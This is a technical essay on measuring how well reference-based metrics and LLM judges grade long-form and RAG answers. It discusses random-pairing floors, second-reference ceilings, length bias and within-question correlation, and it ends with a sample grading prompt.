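Two 2026 studies that share some authors resemble a direct test of reference length. Both use questions posted to the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's summary of the replies to each question as the only reference. Many of these summaries are long and generic. One opens by restating the question and ends with a list of "key discussion themes". BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, ranged from 0.57% to 7.58% across four models.

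*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead used the individual replies as references, half of which are 17 words or shorter. With these references, BLEU-1 ranged from 21.1% to 22.6% across five models, which suggests that long, generic references cut the score by two thirds or more.

The studies' methods don't support that conclusion. Both studies used the same instructions for answering, including a 50-word limit, and both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But the later study scored each answer against every reply to the question, 56 on average, and kept the best score. It also published the average score over all replies, which removes the advantage of having many chances to match.

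| Score (%) | Summary as reference | Average over replies | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 7.6 | 22.0 |
| BLEU-1, Mistral-7B | 6.2 | 7.4 | 21.7 |
| ROUGE-1 F1, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 8.7 | 23.4 |
| ROUGE-1 F1, Mistral-7B | 20.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 |

Almost all of the rise in BLEU-1 comes from keeping the best reply. On ROUGE-1, the long summaries gave more than twice the score of the average reply. The two metrics probably differ because BLEU's brevity penalty sharply lowers the score of a 30-word answer when the reference is much longer, while ROUGE has no such penalty. Generation settings also changed between the studies, so they can't show how much a long reference lowers or raises overlap. They do show that the choice of scoring rule can triple a score while the model and its instructions stay the same.

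The cosine similarities are even harder to compare. In the earlier study, Krishnappa and colleagues reported more than 99% for every model and concluded that the models keep the meaning and change the words, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, a model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and the Bermuda Triangle, but not Earhart, and the similarity was still 99.52%. A bare list of office words got 97.95% against a summary of how people talk at work. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% in that study but 29.2% in *RECOM*, which used a different encoder and individual replies as references. Readers can't interpret either figure without knowing what an unrelated answer would score.

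In another example, a generic answer scored well against a generic reference. Asked about showering in the morning or at night, Mistral-7B answered that either is fine and that it's a matter of personal preference. The reference summary described the replies as a whole in much the same way. The answer's BLEU-1 was 22.4%, more than three times the model's average.

### What the scores look like beside a floor

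In the later study, Krishnappa and colleagues made the missing comparison for every metric. They took each model's answers to 11,528 questions and paired each one with the answer to a different question. The average score of these mismatched pairs is the random-pairing floor. The mismatched answers are the same texts in a different order, so they have exactly the same lengths and style as the real ones but no longer correspond to the question.

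The researchers then measured how well each metric separates real answers from mismatched ones and how well it separates one model from another. For both, they used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Metric | Five models (%) | Random-pairing floor (%) | Largest difference between two models (*d*) |
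|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 | below 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3–86.6 | 84.2 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8–26.6 | 13.8 | 0.53 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 |

Real answers get a raw BERTScore of 86, and answers to a different question get 84. The floor, meaning the score a mismatched answer gets, also makes up three quarters of the BLEU-1 scores. Cosine similarity separates real answers from mismatched ones far better than the other metrics, with a *d* of about 2, compared with about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. However, it gives all five models practically the same score.

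BERTScore precision seemed to be the best metric for ranking the models, but it ranked them in order of average answer length, from Qwen2.5-7B at 12 words to Llama-3.1-8B at 33, with the two wordiest models almost tied. The researchers fitted one straight line to the scores of all five models as a function of word count, subtracted the fitted values, and recalculated the differences between models. After this adjustment, the largest difference in BERTScore precision was only 0.09, down from 0.63, and the largest in BERTScore F1 was 0.11, down from 0.53. MoverScore, another embedding metric, kept most of its modest separation (0.37 before, 0.34 after), but it wasn't the best at detecting mismatched answers, and no metric in the study was good at both ranking models and detecting mismatches.

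The metrics may have failed to rank the five models because they miss real differences in quality, or because the models, which were similar in size, were about equally good. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ranking to settle this, and three LLM judges also found only weak differences. Either way, ranking these models by BERTScore precision would mostly have meant ranking them by brevity.

The floors also depend heavily on how a study combines its references. Rescaling is supposed to bring scores for unrelated sentences close to zero, and it did when the researchers averaged over replies, with floors between −1.5% and 2.6%. Keeping only the best-matching reply raised the average floor to 13.8%, because even a mismatched answer resembles something in a long thread. A published baseline therefore can't replace a floor that the evaluator calculates on the same test set with the same rule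 for combining references.

These were short opinions on subjects from breakfast pastries to the source of happiness, so a mismatched answer was usually about an unrelated subject. In a collection of maintenance manuals, every answer is about maintenance, so cosine similarity's wide margin over the floor would probably shrink considerably. Shared boilerplate would also raise the floors of the overlap metrics.

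### How well does a second correct answer score?

While a floor is the score a bad answer gets, a second-reference ceiling is the score a good answer gets when its writer hasn't seen the reference. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, November 2026) reports such a ceiling for a test set of 1,853 questions about 14 classic novels, where each question requires evidence from at least two distant parts of the book. Two different language models independently wrote a reference answer to each question. A third model graded both sets without being told which model had written which, and each set averaged 91.4 out of 100.

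The researchers then compared the two references with each other and with the answers from their own retrieval system. BERTScore here is the rescaled version.

| Metric | One reference against the other | System against references |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A second good answer gets a ROUGE-L of only 0.20, so the system's 0.16 is less poor than it looks. An LLM judge marked 17% of the system's answers as having the wrong main point or concerning the wrong events. The system was therefore clearly worse than the references, but the gap of 0.04 doesn't show by how much. On cosine similarity the system scores above the ceiling despite these errors, so a developer who used that metric alone would have had no warning of them.

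The ceiling has its own weaknesses. Both references came from language models, which may share habits of phrasing that two people wouldn't. The references were also short, averaging 31 and 51 words, while the system could write up to about 120. This difference in length lowers the system's overlap scores. Without a random-pairing floor, we can't tell whether 0.16 is much closer to the score of a right answer than a wrong one, or hardly above chance. Long, templated references would probably have a higher ceiling, because both writers would include the same boilerplate, but their floor would rise too.

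### Measuring a test set

An evaluator can combine these measurements on any test set. The floor and the length ratio take a few lines of code. The constant answer takes perhaps an hour to write, and the ceiling requires an expert's time.

#### The random-pairing floor

To measure the distortion, an evaluator can shuffle a system's existing answers so that no question keeps its own, then score them against the references as usual. If the test set is small, the evaluator should average the scores over 20 or more shuffles, since one shuffle may happen to pair similar questions. Near-duplicate questions should not exchange answers, because the mismatched answer might be correct.

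On specialist collections, it is worth running a second shuffle that swaps answers only within the same manual or topic. The resulting floor shows whether the metric distinguishes the answer to a question from answers to closely related questions. A metric that passes the first shuffle but fails the second detects only whether an answer is on the right subject.

Each system needs its own floor. In *RECOM*, the ROUGE-1 floor was 13% for the model with the shortest answers and 17% for the one with the longest, although both answered the same questions.

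#### One generic answer to every question

The next test is to submit the same answer for every question, using one of typical reference length that contains only generic statements. Someone who has read a dozen of the references can assemble it from the sentences that recur. This test is harsher than the shuffle because the generic answer is written to fit every question and has none of the specific statements about the wrong thing that shuffled answers contain.

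*Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to continue Reddit conversations, in which the organisers included a system that always replied "I don't know what you mean." Scored against five human replies per conversation, this system got a BLEU-4 of 2.87%, while the 26 submitted systems got between 1.01% and 1.83%. Only the human entry scored higher. On METEOR, it beat all but one of the teams' main systems. But when crowd workers rated how interesting and informative the replies were on a five-point scale, they gave it 2.32, about the same as random replies, compared with 2.87 for the best system and 3.49 for people.

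When the organisers used only one reference per conversation, almost every system beat the constant reply. They suspected that one of the five human replies was often evasive too, and that a single close match was enough for a high score. Using one reference does not help when the references are templated, because every reference contains the generic statements. NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to informative word sequences, ranked the constant reply well below the top systems even with five references, which supports weighting rare words more heavily.

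The question itself is a good third text to test, as the ELI5 results show. It contains no answer, but it shares names and technical terms with the reference, so unlike the generic answer, it scores higher when paired with the right question.

#### The second-reference ceiling

One way to measure the distortion is to have a second expert answer a sample of perhaps 50 questions under the original instructions, without seeing the existing answers, and score the new answers against the existing references. If the test set already has several references per question, an evaluator can set one aside and score both it and the systems' answers against the rest. Yoshino and colleagues did this with six human replies, using five as references and scoring the sixth alongside the systems. If a language model has to write the second reference, it should at least be a different model from the one that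 wrote the first.

Shuffling the second references so that they no longer match their questions gives a floor to compare with the ceiling. If the ceiling is low, reading ten of the pairs usually shows why. The two experts may have said the same thing in different words, or they may have disagreed about what the answer should contain. If they disagreed, the question or the instructions need work.

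#### The length ratio

One way to gauge the distortion is to divide the average length of each system's answers by the average length of the references, and to look at the spread as well as the average. Krishnappa and colleagues advise reporting length-adjusted scores beside the raw ones when the ratio is above 2. For long references, the same advice should apply when the ratio is below 0.5, because the answers are so short that their length limits their F1.

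If the concise system is also the better one, adjusting for length with a fitted line removes part of its quality, because that part looks like an effect of length. With only two or three systems, it is safer to rerun them all with the same word limit and calculate new floors.

### From raw scores to a position between floor and ceiling

With a score *S*, a floor *F* and a ceiling *C*, the normalised score is

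$$D = \frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

The rescaled score is 0 for an answer no better than a random one and 1 for an answer as close to the reference as a second expert's. Radev, Jing and Budzikowska already used this scaling in *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents* to evaluate news summaries made of selected sentences. Their floor is the average score of all possible selections, and their ceiling is the agreement between human judges. In their example the floor is 0.732 and the ceiling 0.841, so a summary that scores 0.833 gets (0.833 − 0.732)/(0.841 − 0.732), or 0.93. They note that the formula is valid only if the judges agree with each other more than chance would produce.

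Applied to ELI5, with the random answer as floor and the longest human answer as ceiling, the formula gives −0.02 for RAG, 0.46 for BART + DPR, 0.76 for the copied question and 1.64 for Krishna and colleagues' system. Rescaling doesn't repair ROUGE-L, but the rescaled scores make it obvious that something is wrong, which the raw scores of 20.0 and 24.4 do not. The copied question answers nothing and still gets 0.76, and Krishna and colleagues' system scores far above the human answer, which people preferred.

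In this invented example, three systems answer the maintenance questions. The references average 200 words, most of them boilerplate, and the metric is ROUGE-1 F1.

| Entry | Average words | Score | Own floor | Score minus own floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 190 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| System 2 | 210 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| System 3 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Constant generic answer | 200 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
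| Second reference | 200 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

System 2 has the highest raw score, and System 3 is far behind. The constant answer beats System 1 and comes within 0.01 of System 2, so the raw scores are no evidence that either long-winded system is answering the questions.

Suppose the evaluator uses the same floor for every system, the 0.48 from the shuffled second references. System 1 then gets (0.52 − 0.48)/(0.60 − 0.48), or 0.33. System 2 gets 0.58, System 3 gets −1.83, and the constant answer gets 0.50. These scores still reward using more boilerplate and still penalise System 3 for being short.

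Using each entry's own floor corrects both faults:

$$D = \frac{S - F_{\text{system}}}{C - F_{\text{second reference}}}$$

System 1 now gets 0.06/0.12, or 0.50, System 2 gets 0.33 and System 3 gets 1.00. Systems no longer get credit for text they would have written for any question. The constant answer always gets exactly 0, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing.

System 3's score of 1.00 is too generous, however, because F1 divides by the combined length of the two texts, so each match adds more to a short answer's score. Multiplying the last column by half the combined length converts it back into words. System 3 has about 15 matching words that depend on the question, compared with about 12 for System 1, 8 for System 2 and 24 for the second expert. The order of the systems stays the same, but System 3 is no longer level with the expert. The second expert's answer matches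 about 120 of the reference's 200 words, but about 96 of those would have matched under any other question, so most of what F1 measures here is unrelated to the question.

Differences this small need error bars. The simplest method is to draw a new set of questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculate everything, and do this 1,000 times. If the order of two systems changes in a large share of the draws, the test set can't rank them. When the floor and ceiling are close, a small error in the ceiling changes the ratio *D* a lot, so *D* should always be reported with the numbers used to calculate it.

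### What to do with the results

If the second reference scores hardly above its own floor, the metric can't separate a good answer from an answer to a different question, and normalisation won't help. The evaluator should stop using the metric to rank systems on that test set. The same applies if the gap between the two scores is clear but smaller than the differences that matter to the project.

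If the gap is reasonable but the constant answer scores about as well as real systems, the references are the first thing to fix. An evaluator can trim 20 or 30 of them to the statements that answer the question, then score everything again. If the constant answer falls sharply while the second reference keeps its margin over its floor, the boilerplate was inflating the constant answer's score, and the remaining references are worth trimming too. Recall suits this comparison better than F1, which would penalise every long answer against the shortened references.

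If the constant answer or the copied question still scores well after trimming, common words and words from the question are probably responsible. *Hindsight* (2021), a paper on training retrieval systems, measured this effect in dialogues that draw on Wikipedia. Replies written without the relevant passage got a word-level F1 of about 15 out of 100, while the best models got about 19. Ignoring common words lowered the score of the uninformed replies to 8, and also ignoring words from the preceding conversation, a measure the paper calls Novel-F1, lowered it to 4. For another dataset, the researchers had to shorten their list of common words because it included numbers and rarer words that could be part of an answer. Anyone who builds such a list from technical manuals should check it for numbers, units and words such as *above* and *not*.

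A system may score above the ceiling only because its answers are closer to the references in length or share their template. If the same language model wrote both the references and the candidate answers, the model's habits may also raise the score. Reading twenty answers beside the source documents will usually show which explanation is right.

If the ceiling is far above the floor, the constant answer is near the bottom and the lengths are similar, the metric is useful for quick, repeated work, such as noticing that a change to the retrieval code made the answers worse. It still doesn't establish that an answer is correct. Answer D in the filter example, which copies the reference but reverses one condition, would have an ordinary floor and a score well above any second expert's.

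## How well do overlap and embedding scores agree with human graders?

A gap between floor and ceiling shows that a metric responds to whether an answer belongs to its question, but not that a higher score means a better answer. To test that, researchers have people grade a set of answers and compare the grades with the metric's scores. Published results range from no agreement to fairly strong agreement, partly because the questions and references differ and partly because researchers calculate agreement in different ways.

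### Ratings and preferences

One test uses ratings. People grade each answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and the researcher correlates the grades with the metric's scores. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's ρ uses only their rank order. Kendall's τ counts pairs of answers:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

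All three run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the metric and the graders put (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%, of the pairs in the same order.

In the other test, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The metric's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score, and random guessing gets 50%. In both tests, the agreement among the graders is a practical upper limit on the metric's agreement with them.

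### Choosing the better of two long answers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in seven fields to choose between two answers to the same Reddit question. Some answers were written by people and some by GPT-3. The preferred answer had the higher ROUGE score in 58% of pairs, the higher BERTScore in 57%, and the higher score on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, in 62%. The experts preferred the longer answer in 68% of pairs and agreed with each other on 80%.

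With only 109 pairs, the margin of error on ROUGE's 58% is about nine percentage points, so ROUGE may have done no better than guessing. The length rule was also tested on 20 extra history pairs, which had no spare answer to use as a reference. These pairs favored the length rule because the human answers were unusually long and the experts usually preferred them. But even if the rule was right on all 20, it was right on about 62% of the other pairs.

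The scores did no better on larger sets of older judgements. On 1,923 pairs of machine answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, ROUGE picked the answer people preferred 53% of the time and BERTScore 51%. On 419 pairs from Krishna and colleagues' ELI5 study, annotators chose the human answer over the machine's 81% of the time. ROUGE agreed with them on only 43% of these pairs, which fits the high ROUGE-L scores that Krishna and colleagues' system got on ELI5. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on thousands of human preferences, and it agreed with the experts on 69% of the expert pairs, barely more than the length rule.

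They concluded that one overall verdict hides too much, and advised researchers to measure qualities such as factuality and completeness separately. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) gives this some support. On its dataset of 1.3 million human preferences, simple linear models that combine nine separate qualities did about as well as leading LLM judges.

Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, ran a preference test with long references, which average about 300 words in the English part. The test has 7,323 comparisons over 1,618 questions from Reddit and Chinese examinations. Annotators picked out the information in the reference that the question called for, then chose the answer that contained more of it or declared a tie.

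| Method | English, % correct | Chinese, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5 | 49.7 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| Human annotators | 83.3 | 76.5 |

The researchers deliberately made the comparisons hard by pairing answers with similar votes or exam marks, or answers from models of similar ability. People still did far better than any metric. Fan and colleagues attribute the metrics' poor performance to the many words that two long answers on one topic share, which leave the few words that matter with little effect on the score.

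On the English pairs, excluding ties, ROUGE is right 57.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. Choosing the longer answer is right 42.7% of the time, so choosing the shorter one would be right about 57% of the time, nearly the same as ROUGE. In the 2023 judgements, however, experts usually preferred the longer answer. A metric that mostly reflects length could therefore look useful on one of these test sets and useless on the other.

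The results for the LLM judges are out of date. GPT-4o appeared in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Even with GPT-4o, ChatEval, in which several copies of the model discuss the answers, reached 70.7% on the English part of a further test by Fan and colleagues, though only 49.9% on the Chinese part. ROUGE and BERTScore don't improve as new judge models are released, so their results could change only if the answers being scored changed. The machine answers here came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Newer systems make fewer gross errors, which probably makes it harder to pick out the better answer by counting words.

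### Three datasets with very different results

Results from ratings are less uniform. For *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian and colleagues had seven language models answer questions from three datasets. People then rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness, with the reference answer in view. The datasets are ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions; ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions that people posted on Yahoo! Answers; and WikiEval, which has factual questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The table gives the Spearman correlations that the paper lists as averages.

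| Metric | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| LLM judge, general instructions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| LLM judge, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L did slightly better than the LLM judge, although the two had the same Kendall's τ of about 0.43, meaning that each put about 72% of pairs in the same order as the human graders. For ROUGE-L, that share was 54% on ASQA and 47% on ANTIQUE. The judge did well on all three datasets and did by far the best on the open-ended questions, where ROUGE-L was useless.

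On ASQA, checking whether a candidate contained the short answers to each interpretation of the question was a better guide to quality than measuring its similarity to a whole reference. The short-answer check had a correlation of 0.41 with human grades, nearly four times that of ROUGE-L on the same long candidates and level with that of the judge under general instructions.

#### What the averages contain

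The paper gives a correlation for each of the seven models and then a row labelled "Average", but the values in that row aren't the means of the seven correlations. The discrepancy is clearest in the ANTIQUE results.

| Metric (ANTIQUE) | Lowest of seven models | Highest | Mean of the seven | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
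| LLM judge, general instructions | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

For BERTScore and the judge, the printed figure lies outside the range of the seven models' correlations, so it cannot be a weighted average of them. Xian and colleagues most likely pooled the answers from all seven models and calculated one correlation, which fits their description of correlations "across the entire dataset". Averaging the models' correlations instead would hardly change the ROUGE-L figure on WikiEval, where the mean is 0.57, but on ASQA it would give 0.18 instead of 0.11.

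If the answers were pooled, the correlation includes differences between models as well as differences between one model's answers, which would explain the gap between the last two columns. Including the differences between models raises the judge's correlation from 0.61 to 0.83, so the judge and the graders must have largely agreed about which models were better. It lowers BERTScore's correlation from 0.02 to −0.24, so the models that people rated higher must have tended to get lower BERTScores. A developer who used BERTScore to choose among these seven models would probably have chosen badly.

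#### Length and rare words

Answer length may account for some of this. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers grew longer, but Xian and colleagues found that the LLM judges became less likely to give low scores. On ANTIQUE, the judges' scores rose with length more than the human ratings did. The metrics and the judges thus err in opposite directions. Xian and colleagues suggest averaging them, which might cancel some of the error but could also hide it.

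ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores also varied strongly with how rare an answer's words were, measured by average inverse document frequency. Human ratings on ANTIQUE and WikiEval showed no clear relationship with rarity. Weighting rare words more heavily helps with boilerplate, but it may also favor answers that graders don't consider better.

### Results from specialist collections

The study closest to a working RAG system over private documents is *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, by Quentin Brabant of the telecommunications company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French from extracts of at most 1,000 words, taken from 479 business documents. Where an extract contained the answer, they also wrote a reference answer and marked the passage that supported it. A RAG system retrieved five passages for each question and passed them to GPT-3.5. Two employees with expertise in language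 technology then rated its answers from 1 to 5. A factual, relevant and suitably detailed answer got a 5, and a factual answer with missing or superfluous information got a 4. The two employees' ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

METEOR correlated with the human ratings "surprisingly well" for a metric from 2005. RAGChecker, which compares answers with references claim by claim, correlated very well, especially its recall score. Metrics of faithfulness and hallucination, which compare the answer with the retrieved passages rather than the reference, correlated only weakly. An answer can be faithful to a passage that doesn't contain what the user asked for.

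With 96 questions, these correlations are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.5, for example, would be compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.64. Brabant therefore doesn't rank the metrics, and the results don't establish that METEOR is better than metrics with similar correlations.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, found a correlation of 0.68 between ROUGE and the grades that people gave to 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The sample is small, but the true correlation is probably above 0.45. On three larger sets of machine-written solutions, the correlation between ROUGE and an LLM judge's scores was 0.69, 0.52 and 0.25. A metric validated on one collection may therefore work much less well on another in the same field.

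*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and cosine similarity between BERT embeddings matched human rankings most reliably. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), which concerns answers to statistics problems, every LLM judge agreed with human graders far better than any traditional metric did. BERTScore correlated with human scores for correctness there, but only on some models' answers.

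### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how tightly a question constrains its answer. A factual question about one Wikipedia page allows little variation in content, so a good answer has to share names, dates and terms with the reference. Many of the questions at Orange asked for a yes or no, a name or a number, and their references came from short extracts. ANTIQUE's questions are open-ended, and a good answer may share only a topic with the reference. The LFQA-E answers were on topic by construction, so ROUGE could distinguish them only by small differences in content.

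Long, generic references combine these cases. The question may be as factual as any in WikiEval, such as how often to change a filter, while most of the reference consists of statements that other questions' references would share. The specific part should favour agreement with graders, while the generic part should weaken it. None of these studies varied the generic share while holding the questions constant, so they don't show what correlation to expect when 80% of a reference is boilerplate. The good results for METEOR and ROUGE-L on factual questions probably don't carry over to such a reference.

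Agreement also depends on the graders' instructions. Xian's graders could see the reference. If a reference contains generic advice, graders who treat it as a checklist will mark down an answer that omits the advice, and the answer's ROUGE score will also be lower. Agreement then rises because both scores reflect the same fault in the reference. Fan's annotators were less susceptible to this problem because they first decided which parts of the reference were needed to answer the question. The experts in the 2023 study judged the answers without a reference.

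### A metric that only detects easy questions

A high correlation can also come from differences in question difficulty. Brabant imagines a metric that estimates how difficult a question is and never looks at the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric's scores would correlate with human ratings. But it would be useless for comparing systems, because every system would get the same score.

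RAGChecker's claim recall measures how much of the reference answer appears in the retrieved passages, without using the system's answer. In Brabant's study, its correlation with human ratings of the system's answers was close to 0.7. A direct measure of retrieval, the share of the marked passage's words that the system retrieved, had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone explains the higher figure and suggests that claim recall also reflects how easy a question is, or how easily the answer can be extracted from the passages.

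Long references can also make ROUGE correlate with human ratings even if word overlap doesn't measure quality. Suppose that complicated questions have longer references and that a system answers every question in about 50 words. On the complicated questions, its ROUGE F1 is low because its answers are much shorter than the references, and its human ratings are low because the questions are hard.

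In an invented example, graders score system X one point higher than system Y on each of four questions. The difficulty metric uses only the question, while the overlap metric uses the answers, but its scores depend heavily on each question's reference.

| Question | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Difficulty metric, X and Y | Overlap, X | Overlap, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
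| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

An evaluator could calculate agreement from these numbers in four ways, here with Pearson's *r*.

| Calculation | Difficulty metric | Overlap metric |
|---|---|---|
| One system across the four questions | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| All eight answers pooled | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| Average score of each system | X and Y level | X ahead |
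| X and Y compared within each question | X and Y level | 1.00 |

When only one system is evaluated, the useless metric looks perfect and the overlap metric looks worse than useless, even though the overlap metric scores X above Y on every question. Brabant argues that a study of one system can at least rule out metrics that correlate poorly with the ratings. That is true if a score needs to mean the same thing on every question, for example to flag bad answers in daily use. But such a study could also rule out a metric that works for someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better.

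In a machine translation study, *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a metric to predict the quality of a translation from the source text alone. They compared it with metrics from a 2023 competition, using Chinese-to-English translations. When they pooled all translations, it ranked fourth, ahead of several widely used metrics that read the translation. When they calculated a correlation for each translation system separately and averaged the results, it ranked third. It came last only when they compared translations of the same source text, because it gives them all the same score.

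Switching from the pooled calculation to comparison within source texts also changed the ranks of genuine metrics. Statistically indistinguishable metrics share a place, so the pooled ranking has 24 places and the within-text ranking has 14. A prompted GPT-4 judge rose from seventh place to first. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, went from 21st of 24 to 8th of 14, so pooling had made it look worse than it was. BLEU went from 19th of 24 to 11th of 14, which is near the bottom in both rankings.

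*EuroExec* (2026) tests language models on decisions that European executives face, and 32 of its questions have answers written by experts. Across individual answers, expert grades correlated at 0.37 with a version of ROUGE-L and at 0.27 with BLEU, but neither metric reproduced the experts' ranking of the models. The paper suggests that the weak correlation may come from certain right words or phrases in the answers. Differences in difficulty between questions would explain the correlation equally well, and would also explain why it disappears when the models are ranked.

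Preference tests avoid this problem, since both answers in a pair belong to the same question. This may explain why overlap metrics did poorly in those tests, while their best results, on WikiEval, at Orange and in German law, come from correlations that compare answers to different questions. Xian's correlations compare answers across questions both for single models and in the averages. The judge's 0.83 on ANTIQUE has the same weakness, but its agreement with people about which models were better can't come from differences between questions, because all seven models answered the same ones.

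### Comparing several systems on each question

The remedy is to collect answers from several systems and measure agreement within each question. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, give the formula. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system *i* on question *j*, and $z_{ij}$ the human rating of the same answer. With *N* systems, *M* questions and a correlation coefficient *c*,

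$$C_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((x_{1j},\dots,x_{Nj}),\,(z_{1j},\dots,z_{Nj})\big)$$

For each question, the evaluator calculates the correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings across the systems, then averages these correlations over all questions. A difficult question lowers all the systems' ratings together, which leaves the correlation unchanged. With only two systems, each question contributes 1 or −1, so the average reflects how often the automatic score and the human graders prefer the same system.

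Gao and colleagues compared the four calculations on 30 sets of ratings and 32 metrics. Pooling was best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable ranking of them, and comparison within each question came second on both counts. This seems to favour pooling, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Question difficulty doesn't change from one half of a test set to the other, so a metric that detects it will do equally well on both.

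Few projects have several finished systems, but most can compare an earlier version, a different language model, or another retrieval setting. Brabant recommends using at least two systems that represent those the metric will later have to compare. Adding a deliberately broken system would make almost any metric look good. Grading takes the most work, since three systems and 96 questions produce 288 answers to rate. If graders can rate only 120 answers, a developer will usually learn more about a metric from 40 questions with three answers each than from 120 questions with one.

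The correlation for a question is undefined if the graders give every system the same rating or the metric gives every system the same score. Leaving out questions where only the metric's scores are tied hides its failure to separate the systems, so it is better to count those correlations as zero, and to report how many questions had tied ratings. That number may be large with two or three systems and a five-point scale. Asking graders which answer is better, with ties allowed, gives finer distinctions for the same effort.

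Comparing answers to the same question removes the influence of the question but not that of an answer's length or style. Perrella and colleagues also trained a metric that takes only the translation as input, so it can measure little beyond fluency. It ranked level with BLEU even when the comparison was between translations of the same source text. A developer who validates a metric should therefore use the same calculation to check how well answer length agrees with the graders. If length agrees with them as well as ROUGE does, the ROUGE scores are no more useful than a word count.

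## What does an LLM judge do with a long, generic reference?

An LLM judge is a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. In the tests by Xian, Fan and their colleagues, judges agreed with people more often than ROUGE did on most datasets. A judge can recognise that *quarterly* means *every three months*. It can also notice that answer D in the filter example reverses a condition, even though D copies the rest of the reference. But when the prompt includes a 200-word reference, the judge has to work out which of the reference's statements matter, and most prompts include little guidance on this.

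### Four judge designs

The simplest design gives the judge only the question and the answer. The judge then relies on what it learned in training, and it tends to be lenient. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges this way on exam questions, mathematics and chat tasks. On average, the share of answers that a judge marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The problem is probably worse for a private collection, because the judge wasn't trained on its documents.

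A second design also gives the judge the reference, and judges then tend to be strict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, gave a judge short factual answers with lists of accepted references. Of 624 answers, the judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete.

In the third design, the judge chooses between two systems' answers, with or without a reference as a guide. This removes the effect of question difficulty, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs per question.

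In the fourth design, the judge sees a system's answer and the reference side by side and picks the better one. It isn't told which is which, so the reference is judged on the same terms as the system's answer. Each system's score is the share of questions on which its answer beats the reference. Ten systems need only ten comparisons per question.

### What a grading prompt contains

A short prompt for the second design might look like this:

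```
You are an examiner grading answers about technical manuals.
Question: {question}
Reference answer: {reference}
Answer to grade: {candidate}
Mark the answer CORRECT if it agrees with the reference answer.
Mark it INCORRECT if it contradicts the reference answer or
leaves out something important.
Give your reasons in two sentences, then the mark on its own line.
```

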